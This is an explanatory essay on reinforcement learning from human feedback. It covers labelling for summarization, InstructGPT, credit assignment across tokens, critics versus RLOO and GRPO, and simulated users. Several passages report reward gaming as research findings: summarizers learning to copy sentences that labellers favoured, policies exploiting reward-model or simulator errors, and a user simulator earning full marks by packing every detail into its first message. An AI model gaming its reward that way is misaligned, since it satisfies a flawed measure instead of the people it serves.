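The method was not designed to encourage copying. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for untuned GPT-2. When they started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries, the policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. However, it paraphrased badly, and only 11 of 30 summaries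 were accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. Labellers preferred the model that copied more by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

Labellers ranked copied text above summaries written by people, and accuracy alone does not explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The labels were also noisy. Two labellers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices and about 61% for two of the researchers.

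Later evidence from Stiennon and colleagues suggests that this explanation fits Reddit better than news. Their closely trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the margin was large, and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The reference summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had seen the headline. On Reddit, however, simple copying did poorly with these labellers, while Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had preferred it to the human summaries 97% of the time. In both cases the policy learned what its labellers rewarded, so improving the summaries required improving the labels.

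### Better labels for Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues therefore redesigned the labelling process. They sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices between two summaries would agree half the time, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the four-way ones from 2019.

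Labellers spent thousands of hours on the dataset, which grew to 64,832 comparisons. In 2017, labelling had taken about five hours per Atari game.

The models also changed, following the design of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained them to imitate the human summaries in the Reddit dataset. The resulting supervised model served as both the policy's starting point and the reference model in the penalty. In 2019, the critic had shared a network with the policy. It now had its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model, so that its updates could not damage the pretrained policy early in training.

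The policy trained for one million episodes, writing a summary of fewer than 48 tokens in each. The reward model scored only the finished summary, and the discount factor was 1, compared with 0.99 or 0.995 in 2017. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, while training an Atari agent in 2017 took about one day on a machine with a single, older GPU.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better than either. Its summaries were also longer, and so covered more of a post. Adjusting for length lowered its preference rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation-only model of the same size.

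The reward model tended to favour longer summaries. When a labeller's edit improved a summary but also shortened it, the larger reward model chose the edited version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

The policies also did well on news articles, which they had never trained on. The larger one performed almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long. This suggests that the policies had learned something from the labels about summaries in general, not just about how people summarize on Reddit.

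The comparison with supervised learning is unequal because the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful human work, while the supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. In a fair test, labellers would have spent the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for the supervised model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive. Their results therefore show that the method works, but not that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

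### InstructGPT

The 2017 system learned a separate reward function for each game or robot, and Ziegler and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each style. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model to score stories, translations, summaries, code explanations and anything else a user might ask for. The prompt defined the task, and labellers had to work out what its author wanted.

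The training had three steps. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these responses. Labellers then ranked model responses to 33,207 prompts to train the reward model. Finally, PPO trained the policy for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels and all came from people using OpenAI's models through a web interface. Responses could be up to 1,000 tokens long, and $\beta$ was 0.02. The researchers trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, because training a larger one was unstable and took more compute.

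| | The 2017 system | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Atari games and simulated robots | Story continuation in a style; summaries of news and Reddit posts | Summaries of Reddit posts | Following written instructions |
| Starting policy | Randomly initialized network | Pretrained GPT-2, with further training on books for the style tasks | GPT-3-style model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | GPT-3 trained to imitate labellers' responses |
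| Episode length | One continuous run on Atari, since the agent never received the end signal; fixed length on robots | 24 tokens for stories; up to 75 for summaries | Fewer than 48 tokens | Up to 1,000 tokens |
| Unit compared | Two clips of 1–2 seconds, usually from different states | Four responses to one prompt | Two summaries of one post | Four to nine responses to one prompt |
| Number of labels | 700 per robot task; 5,500 per game | 5,000 per style; 60,000 per summary dataset | 64,832 | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
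| Algorithm | A2C on Atari; TRPO on robots | PPO | PPO | PPO |

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

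Much of this improvement could have come from imitating the contractors' responses. But InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter model whose training stopped after the imitation step. The reward model and reinforcement learning therefore added something the demonstrations had not taught, although they also used more human labour.

On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's outputs included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced toxic text about 25% less often than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

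The human judges in these tests mostly came from the group whose preferences had trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that such a test shows only that the policy fits its labellers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other people who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. However, the new judges came from the same labour suppliers, so their choices are weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

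The training also made the policy worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not restore the lost performance, and it sharply reduced the reward. Staying close to the reference model on customers' prompts was evidently not enough to preserve abilities that those prompts rarely required. Mixing in updates that trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text worked much better, though it did not recover everything. Labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the uncorrected one, and Ouyang and colleagues call this version InstructGPT.

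Some of InstructGPT's faults resemble the copying by the 2019 summarization models. It often hedged at length when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They had also told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the training labels reflected slightly different priorities from those used in the evaluation.

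All this took little computing compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT from a pretrained model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second.

Only 8.4% of the prompts whose responses labellers ranked were chat conversations, while nearly half asked for open-ended text such as a story. A chat prompt contained the conversation so far, and the policy wrote the next reply. The reward model scored the reply and the episode ended, so the policy never received the user's answer. Ouyang and colleagues describe this set-up as a bandit environment.

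## Is writing a response one decision or many?

Writing a response can be correctly described as one decision or as many. When the only reward comes at the end, both descriptions lead to the same training update on average. They differ in how an algorithm estimates that update and in whether it can reward one part of a response more than another.

Ouyang and colleagues describe writing a response as both one decision and many within a single paragraph. They call their environment a bandit, which makes the whole response one action, but their training algorithm, PPO, treats every token as an action. It applies the KL penalty to each token. It also uses a critic to estimate the reward still to come while the response is unfinished, a stage that doesn't exist in a one-step problem.

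In the token-by-token description, writing a response is a Markov decision process whose actions are tokens. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that the reward is typically zero until the response ends and that the discount factor is commonly 1.

If we treat writing a response as one decision, the prompt is the context of a contextual bandit and the whole response is a single action. This works because nothing happens between tokens except that the program appends the one the policy chose. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible actions for a 24-token response, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for stories. The policy still chooses those tokens one at a time.

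### Why the two descriptions agree

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A bandit algorithm multiplies this gradient by the response's reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, which is an estimate of the usual reward. The multiplier passes through the sum:

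$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token-by-token algorithm weights each token by the return from that point on, minus a baseline. If every reward before the last is zero and the discount is 1, the return is $R$ at every token, so the formula is the same as the one that treats the whole response as a single decision. For example, with a score of 2 and a baseline of 1.5, each token gets a weight of 0.5, regardless of the response's length.

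The token-by-token algorithm may use a different baseline at each position, because it can look at the partial response. This changes individual updates but not their average. For any state $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so whatever multiple of the gradient the baseline removes averages out to nothing. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy, and a poor one makes them noisier.

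The agreement depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 48-token response would receive only 62% of the final reward, and the first token of a 1,000-token response about 0.004%. Training would then act almost entirely on the last part of a long response.

Every token in a response gets the same weight, even though some words matter more than others. The differences emerge over many samples. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy writes "It is Canberra", which scores 2, and "It is Sydney", which scores 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Both responses begin with "It is", so the updates for those words cancel exactly. The remaining updates make "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less probable.

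The 2017 reward model learned which steps mattered by averaging over many clips, since each comparison pushed the predicted rewards for all 25 steps of a clip equally. In language-model RLHF, the reward model gives one number for the whole response, so a similar averaging happens while the policy trains.

### Credit in the 2017 system

The policy in the 2017 system received a predicted reward at every step. Suppose the reward model gives three successive moves in Pong rewards of 0, 1 and −1, because the agent wins a point and then loses one. At the Atari discount of 0.99, and ignoring everything afterwards, the returns are

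$$G_3 = -1, \qquad G_2 = 1 + 0.99 \times (-1) = 0.01, \qquad G_1 = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099.$$

The losing move gets a return of −1 and the winning move 0.01. If the algorithm treated the three moves as a single action, their total reward would be 0 and every move would get the same weight. The step-by-step calculation does better because it leaves out rewards that came before a move, which the move cannot have caused. In language-model RLHF, there are no earlier scores to leave out.

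The winning move's return is still small because the loss comes right after it, but a critic can correct for this. If the critic had valued the state before the winning move at −0.9, because a loss was already likely, the move's advantage would be $0.01 - (-0.9) = 0.91$.

Christiano and colleagues also needed the critic for a more basic reason. Atari agents never received an end signal, so there was no final return to wait for. At each five-step update, A2C added up the predicted rewards in those steps and used the critic's estimate for everything after them:

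$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}).$$

Bootstrapping means replacing future rewards with the critic's estimate of them. It lets the agent learn from an unfinished run, but errors in the critic's estimate lead to errors in assigning credit.

### What the critic does in PPO

PPO for language models usually keeps a critic, although every response does end. It combines the critic's estimates through generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the change in estimated value at each token:

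$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value after the final token is zero. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is the immediate change in the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$ and a discount of 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the credit is $R - V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, and the average update is the same as the bandit update.

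Take "It is Canberra" again, with a score of 2. Suppose the critic's estimate is 1.5 for the prompt alone, 1.6 after "It" and 1.4 after "It is". Leaving out the KL penalty, the credit is:

| Method | "It" | "is" | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, baseline 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Critic as baseline, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Critic alone, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

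With the critic alone, most of the credit goes to the word that answers the question. But "is" gets a negative weight only because the critic's estimate fell by 0.2, which may be a mistake. A low $\lambda$ reduces the noise from the rest of the response but may add bias. The 2017 robot experiments used $\lambda = 0.97$ with a discount of 0.995, so a change in the critic's estimate counted half as much for an action about 20 steps earlier.

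A critic for text is difficult to train because it must predict a response's score from the first few words. Ouyang and colleagues initialize the critic from the reward model, but that model was trained to score complete responses.

### Training without a critic

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF for language models needs an algorithm as complex as PPO. PPO keeps up to four networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic) and is hard to tune. Its designers meant it to keep updates small and steady in problems where a large update could wreck the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that this is rarely a danger for a pretrained policy, because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step.

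They first changed PPO one part at a time, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The reward fell each time they lowered $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The best setting, $\lambda = 1$, uses the critic only as a baseline. PPO also clips its objective when an update would move a token's probability too far from its value under the policy that wrote the response. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it, if anything, helped slightly.

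They then compared PPO with simpler methods:

- **Vanilla policy gradient** still treats each token as an action and trains a critic, but only as a baseline.
- **REINFORCE**, a method from 1992, treats the whole response as one action. Its baseline here is the average of all rewards so far in training.
- **REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO)** samples $k$ responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others.

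If RLOO samples four responses with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 1.5, the baseline for the best one is $(1.5 + 1 + 1.5)/3 \approx 1.33$, so its tokens get a weight of about 0.67. The worst gets −0.67 and the other two get 0. Like a critic's estimate, the baseline is specific to the prompt, but RLOO doesn't need a critic. Generating the extra responses takes time.

The tests used Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries and the Anthropic conversations, and Llama on the conversations only. All methods in a test used the same reward model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one in the dataset.

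| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The comparison between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient is the most direct evidence on whether to model tokens separately. REINFORCE led by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Treating tokens as actions therefore brought no benefit here, even though it required training another network. The gaps are small and the two methods also use different baselines, so the results do not show that treating tokens as actions does harm.

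PPO's much larger deficit is harder to interpret. On the conversations, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote responses averaging about 16 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four samples. Responses that short suggest that this PPO run went wrong. A better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap, since Ouyang and colleagues used PPO successfully.

The results also depend on a reward model and an AI judge. In the preprint, Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their results against people's preferences. They also did not study over-optimization, and a method that raises the reward model's score faster may exploit that model's errors sooner.

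### The case for crediting tokens separately

Treating the response as one action ignores the order in which the policy writes the tokens, though each token constrains the ones after it. If a summary names the wrong person, the remaining tokens can only continue from the mistake or correct it. Treating the response as one action also gives all its tokens a single score. If a response with nine good sentences and one false claim scores above the baseline, the update makes the false claim more probable too. Other samples will correct this eventually, but the longer the response, the more tokens share the same score.

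The KL penalty can also be split across tokens. Suppose a three-token response scores 2 and its tokens incur penalties of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the response is treated as one action, its return is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and with a baseline of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.5. If each token's return instead includes only the score and the penalties from that token onwards, the returns are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9, so the weights are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The choice of a token cannot change the penalties on earlier tokens, so leaving those out removes noise without changing the average update.

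The penalty gives a signal at every token, but that signal only measures distance from the reference model, so it is a weak argument for crediting each token separately. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the signal does not help the policy find a response that scores higher. Ahmadian and colleagues likewise dismiss the intermediate rewards as not meaningful.

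Chan and colleagues therefore tried to divide the score itself among the tokens. The reward model is a transformer, a network that builds its output by assigning a weight, known as attention, to each token it reads. Their method, Attention Based Credit, takes these weights from the last layer and gives each token a proportional share of the score. If "It is Canberra" scores 2 and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the token rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6.

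The shares add up to the original score, so each response earns the same total reward as before and the best possible policy stays the same. Chan and colleagues prove this using a known result on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. But the updates during training are different. A token that follows the heavily weighted words gets only the small shares that remain, even if it changed the score of the whole response.

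They compared this with ordinary PPO, which gets the reward at the end, and with PPO that spreads the reward evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and model | Attention Based Credit | Reward at the end | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
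| One-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, the method reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On dialogue, an automated judge preferred the method's responses to those of ordinary PPO 69% of the time.

In another test on film reviews, Chan and colleagues forced responses into length ranges from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As responses grew longer, ordinary PPO became less stable and often lost a good policy it had already found, although the runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short responses. The versions with token-level rewards stayed stable. Spreading the reward evenly across tokens was enough to keep training stable, although it adds no information about which tokens mattered.

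The way generalized advantage estimation weights later rewards suggests why. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward at the end of a 25-token response reaches the first token with 29% of its weight, compared with about 0.05% in a 150-token response. The first token's advantage then depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. Spreading the reward puts some of it near every token, which makes the critic's task easier. Chan and colleagues found that the critic's error fell sharply with their method.

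Chan and colleagues compared their method with PPO but did not test REINFORCE or RLOO, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not test token-level rewards. The two sets of results are compatible because a critic has difficulty working out how much each token contributed to a single reward at the end of a response. Training improves if rewards come closer to the tokens that earned them, or if the algorithm stops relying on the critic to assign that credit. Chan and colleagues did not tune their settings extensively, so ordinary PPO may be less fragile than it looked in their experiments.

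Other methods try to divide the reward more accurately across a response. One is to run the reward model on partial responses, but Zhang (2025) warns in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that the scores may be wrong because the model was trained only on complete ones. Zhang proposes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings according to each member's average contribution. Here, the tokens or phrases of a finished response are the team members.

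People can also judge each part of a response directly. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe how researchers trained one on human labels for every step of solutions to mathematical problems. This is closer to the 2017 method, in which people judged short clips rather than whole games. It also takes much more labelling, and automatic estimates used in place of human labels have often been worse.

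### Critics in current training

Yang and colleagues found that by 2026, most research on reinforcement learning for language models had moved away from critics, and nearly all methods assigned credit based on the complete return. Bootstrapping, which the 2017 agents relied on, remains largely unexplored for language models. PPO is still one of the two most common algorithms, along with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

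That baseline is almost the same as RLOO's. For rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 1.5, the group average is 1.5 and the differences are 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. These are three quarters of the RLOO weights, because each response's baseline now includes its own reward.

Huang, Anupam and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, use the same group average and describe their problem as a contextual bandit. They avoid a critic because earlier work found that value estimates for language tasks are highly biased. They also leave out rewards for intermediate steps, since it is hard to predict whether a partial answer will lead to a correct one. Their tasks are mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so their results do not show how well the approach works with human preferences. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers still argue for critics on long tasks.

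## What took the place of the game or the simulator?

In the 2017 system, a program computed the result of each action. When the Atari agent chose a joystick move, the emulator, a program that runs the original game, computed the next screen. When the robot agent chose joint torques, MuJoCo computed where the limbs went. Language-model RLHF has no such program. Nothing outside the model changes between tokens, so a whole response can count as one action.

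### What the environment did in 2017

The agent could not compute the consequences of its actions in advance, so it had to discover them by acting in the emulator or the simulator. Little of this uncertainty came from chance. An Atari emulator is close to deterministic, so the same moves from the same start produce nearly the same game. The standard set-up, which Christiano and colleagues used, therefore begins each game with up to 30 do-nothing moves so that games don't all start alike.

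The agent's earlier actions also affected the situations it faced in the environment. A paddle that has just moved to the bottom of the screen is badly placed for the next ball. Over a whole run, a better policy reaches different states. For example, an agent that clears the first level of Space Invaders sees a second level that a random agent may never reach.

Earlier work by Wilson and colleagues assumed that the experimenter could reset the system to an arbitrary state. Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption because their robots had too many moving parts. The robot would never reach most random combinations of joint positions and speeds, and the behaviour the researchers wanted occupies only a small part of the states it could reach. Their clips therefore began wherever the agent happened to be, so contractors had to ignore how it had got there.

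### Information that the environment gave away

An environment can also reveal the goal. The researchers covered the score on the Atari screen because, if it had stayed visible, the reward model could have learned from a few comparisons that people prefer clips in which the number goes up. The experiment would then have tested whether a network can read the score.

The end of an episode gives away information less obviously. In the standard robot tasks, a run stops when the robot falls over. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives every step a reward of 0.05. At a discount of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth

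$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.99} = 5,$$

while falling over is worth 0 from then on. The agent would learn to stay upright without a single useful label. If the constant were −0.05, it would learn to fall as quickly as possible. Comparisons cannot settle which of these happens, because they leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. When a run never ends, the same constant raises or lowers the value of every state equally, so it makes no action look better than another.

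Christiano and colleagues therefore removed episodes whose length depended on the agent's actions. On the robot tasks, they replaced the early stop with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The penalty was part of the hidden true reward, so the agent had to learn about it from labels. On Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent was not told when it lost a life or when the game ended. The program that produced synthetic labels counted a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

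Dying was still a disadvantage because it sent the agent back to the opening screen, away from any rewards that come only later in the game. But the agent had to discover this by playing, and human feedback was its only guide to what was worth reaching.

### A transition that only adds a token

In text, the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. Yang and colleagues call this the key difference from typical reinforcement learning, because the transitions are deterministic and all the randomness lies in the policy. Every $P$ factor in the probability of a trajectory equals 1, which leaves

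$$p(\tau) = p(x)\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing the prompt.

Language model trainers know the rule for updating the state exactly, since each token is appended to the text, and they can apply it with almost no computation. The policy therefore has nothing to learn about what happens after a token. This is a larger change than determinism, since an Atari emulator is nearly deterministic too.

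It also means that anyone can restore an earlier state by copying the text. Tree search, which Yang and colleagues describe as a way to explore during training, returns to a partial answer and tries other continuations from there. Trainers can draw as many responses to one prompt as their computing budget allows. The labellers' choice among four continuations and the baselines in RLOO and GRPO all depend on having several responses to the same prompt.

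Ziegler and colleagues used samples from the reference model to estimate the best score any policy could get at a given distance from it. In the test that used a review classifier in place of human judgment, they drew many continuations of the same excerpt and gave the high-scoring ones more weight. After two million training episodes, a small policy with 124 million parameters was still well short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only near the reference model, because further away the best continuations are so rare in its samples that finding them takes too much computation.

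The next prompt does not depend on the last response. Ziegler and colleagues write the quantity they maximize as an average over prompts $x$ from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ from the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

The policy does not affect which prompts are drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If it answers a question about tax badly, the next prompt, perhaps a request for a poem, is no harder as a result. The policy still determines which partial responses it passes through, so the text that the reward model scores changes during training.

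### What remains of an environment

Training still needs something to supply the first state, the reward and the end of the episode. The first state is a prompt, and researchers choose the prompts the policy trains on. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169, all from forums that a general reader could follow and with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

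People seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers write the first prompts. Users of an early InstructGPT supplied the rest. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed near-duplicates. These users were writing for an earlier version of the model, so the prompts did depend on a past policy. But this dependence arose between training runs, so the training algorithm could not assign credit for it.

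Only the reward model still responds to what the policy does. In 2017, the simulator showed the robot falling and the reward model scored the fall. If a language model writes a faulty program during this kind of training, nothing runs the program, so the reward model has to detect the fault from the text.

The 2017 researchers hid the end of an episode from their agent, but in Stiennon and colleagues' work the policy ends the episode itself by producing a special end-of-sequence token. This does not bring back the constant-reward problem, because each response gets one score regardless of its length.

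Ziegler and colleagues needed an extra rule because they wanted labellers to see continuations that stopped at a sensible place. They showed labellers only stories with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each one there. For summaries, they required a line break between tokens 55 and 75. During reinforcement learning, any response without such a stopping point received a fixed score of −1. They call the full stop a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, and chose it because it was easy to build into training.

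The effect of the fixed score of −1 depends on the reward's zero point. The researchers had rescaled the reward model so that the reference model's responses averaged 0 with a variance of 1, which puts −1 one standard deviation below that average. A continuation that would have scored 2 loses 3 points if its full stop is missing, so the penalty grows as the policy improves. If typical scores had been around −5, leaving out the full stop would usually have raised the score.

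More recent training on reasoning tasks still uses the reward to control response length. Yang and colleagues describe one method, ThinkPrune, that gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit each round. Another, LEASH, raises the penalty on length when responses exceed a target and lowers it when they are shorter.

### The user's next message

Conversation is the case where text has real dynamics. Let $s_t$ be the conversation so far, $y_t$ the assistant's message and $u_t$ the user's reply. Then

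$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t, u_t), \qquad u_t \sim P_{\text{user}}(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t).$$

Nobody has a formula for $P_{\text{user}}$, and two people may answer the same message differently. A reinforcement learning environment can have unknown and random dynamics, so a user fits the general idea of one better than Pong does.

Training on logged conversations removes this transition. Trainers cut the log just before one of the assistant's messages and treat everything up to that point as the prompt for a single reply, as in Ouyang and colleagues' chat data. Continuing the episode from the log would not work, because the user's next message responds to the logged assistant's reply, not the new policy's. For example, a user asks for a restaurant booking, the logged assistant asks how many people are coming, and the user answers "four". If the new policy instead asks what time they want to eat, "four"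 is the wrong answer but could be mistaken for a time.

Training on single replies is a disadvantage when a reply's benefits come later in the conversation. For example, if a user's request is ambiguous, guessing what they meant might produce an answer that scores 1, while asking a question scores 0.5 but leads to an answer that scores 2. A policy trained on single replies learns to guess. Labellers can prevent this by rating the question highly, but then they have to predict how the user would respond and how the conversation would turn out. The contractors in 2017 could leave later consequences to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which can't account for them when an episode ends after one reply.

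### Simulated users and tools

Work from 2025 and 2026 restores state transitions, either by having a second language model play the user or by letting the policy act on a program. *MIMESIS* (2026) takes the first approach, with a trained user simulator that writes the user's messages and stays fixed while the assistant learns. The assistant completes a group of conversations for each task, and GRPO compares their rewards. The updates apply to the tokens the assistant wrote, and the user's words are part of the state. The policy gradient can be computed without a formula for the user's behavior, just as it can be in Pong without a formula for how the ball bounces.

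*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) applies a similar design to assistants that also use tools. The assistants, built on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first learned to imitate 1,580 annotated conversations. The 8-billion-parameter model then held eight simulated conversations from each starting point. The simulated user sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls or their raw results, and occasionally changes its mind or withholds information.

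A simulated user is itself a trained model and can be wrong about people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains the simulator with reinforcement learning and finds that it can earn full marks for covering its task by putting every detail into the first message. Real users don't naturally do this, so the training also rewards natural behaviour. *TRACER* (2026) instead scores its simulator on how closely a whole conversation follows a real one. In its conversations the user can drop out, so the assistant no longer decides alone when an episode ends.

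These errors matter because an assistant can learn to exploit a faulty simulator, much as it can exploit a faulty reward model. The 2017 agents did not face this problem because the emulator was the game they were meant to play, not an approximation of it.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach and trained language models on four interactive tasks. It used a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters for the shopping task and one with 0.5 billion for the other three. In each round, the model played 16 times from each of 8 initial states, with up to 5 turns per play. Training ran for 100 to 200 rounds, with either PPO or GRPO.

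| Task | Turns | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit: choosing between risky options | One | Random | Improved, then collapsed; PPO did better |
| Sokoban: a puzzle with irreversible moves | Several | Deterministic | Improved, then collapsed; PPO did better |
| Frozen Lake: planning a path when moves can go wrong | Several | Random | GRPO was more stable |
| WebShop: shopping on a website | Several | Set by the website | Both algorithms succeeded |

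In the collapsed runs, the model's varied reasoning gave way to a few repeated phrases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training over several turns, but in their own experiments, runs on the single-turn bandit task collapsed and runs on the multi-turn WebShop task did not. They suggest that WebShop went well because the model already did fairly well on it before training.

Their most useful remedy was to train only on starting points where the 16 attempts had very different outcomes. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of starting points with the most varied outcomes delayed the collapse from about round 100 to round 140, and keeping only the top 50% prevented it.

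The reward in these experiments came from the tasks themselves, with 0.1 deducted for answers in the wrong format. *MIMESIS* also trains its assistant on task rewards. As in the 2017 paper, the transitions are unknown, but no human compares pairs of attempts.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) set out a formal model that would combine the two. Its actions include writing a token, calling a tool, asking the user a clarifying question and stopping. Writing a token has a deterministic result, while calling a tool has a random one. The reward combines automatic checks, a Bradley–Terry preference score and a KL penalty. However, all fifteen models they trained used the single-turn version. They made the preference data by damaging good text, either cutting passages short, shuffling their sentences or pairing them with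 the wrong prompt.

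## Does a pretrained language model still have to explore?

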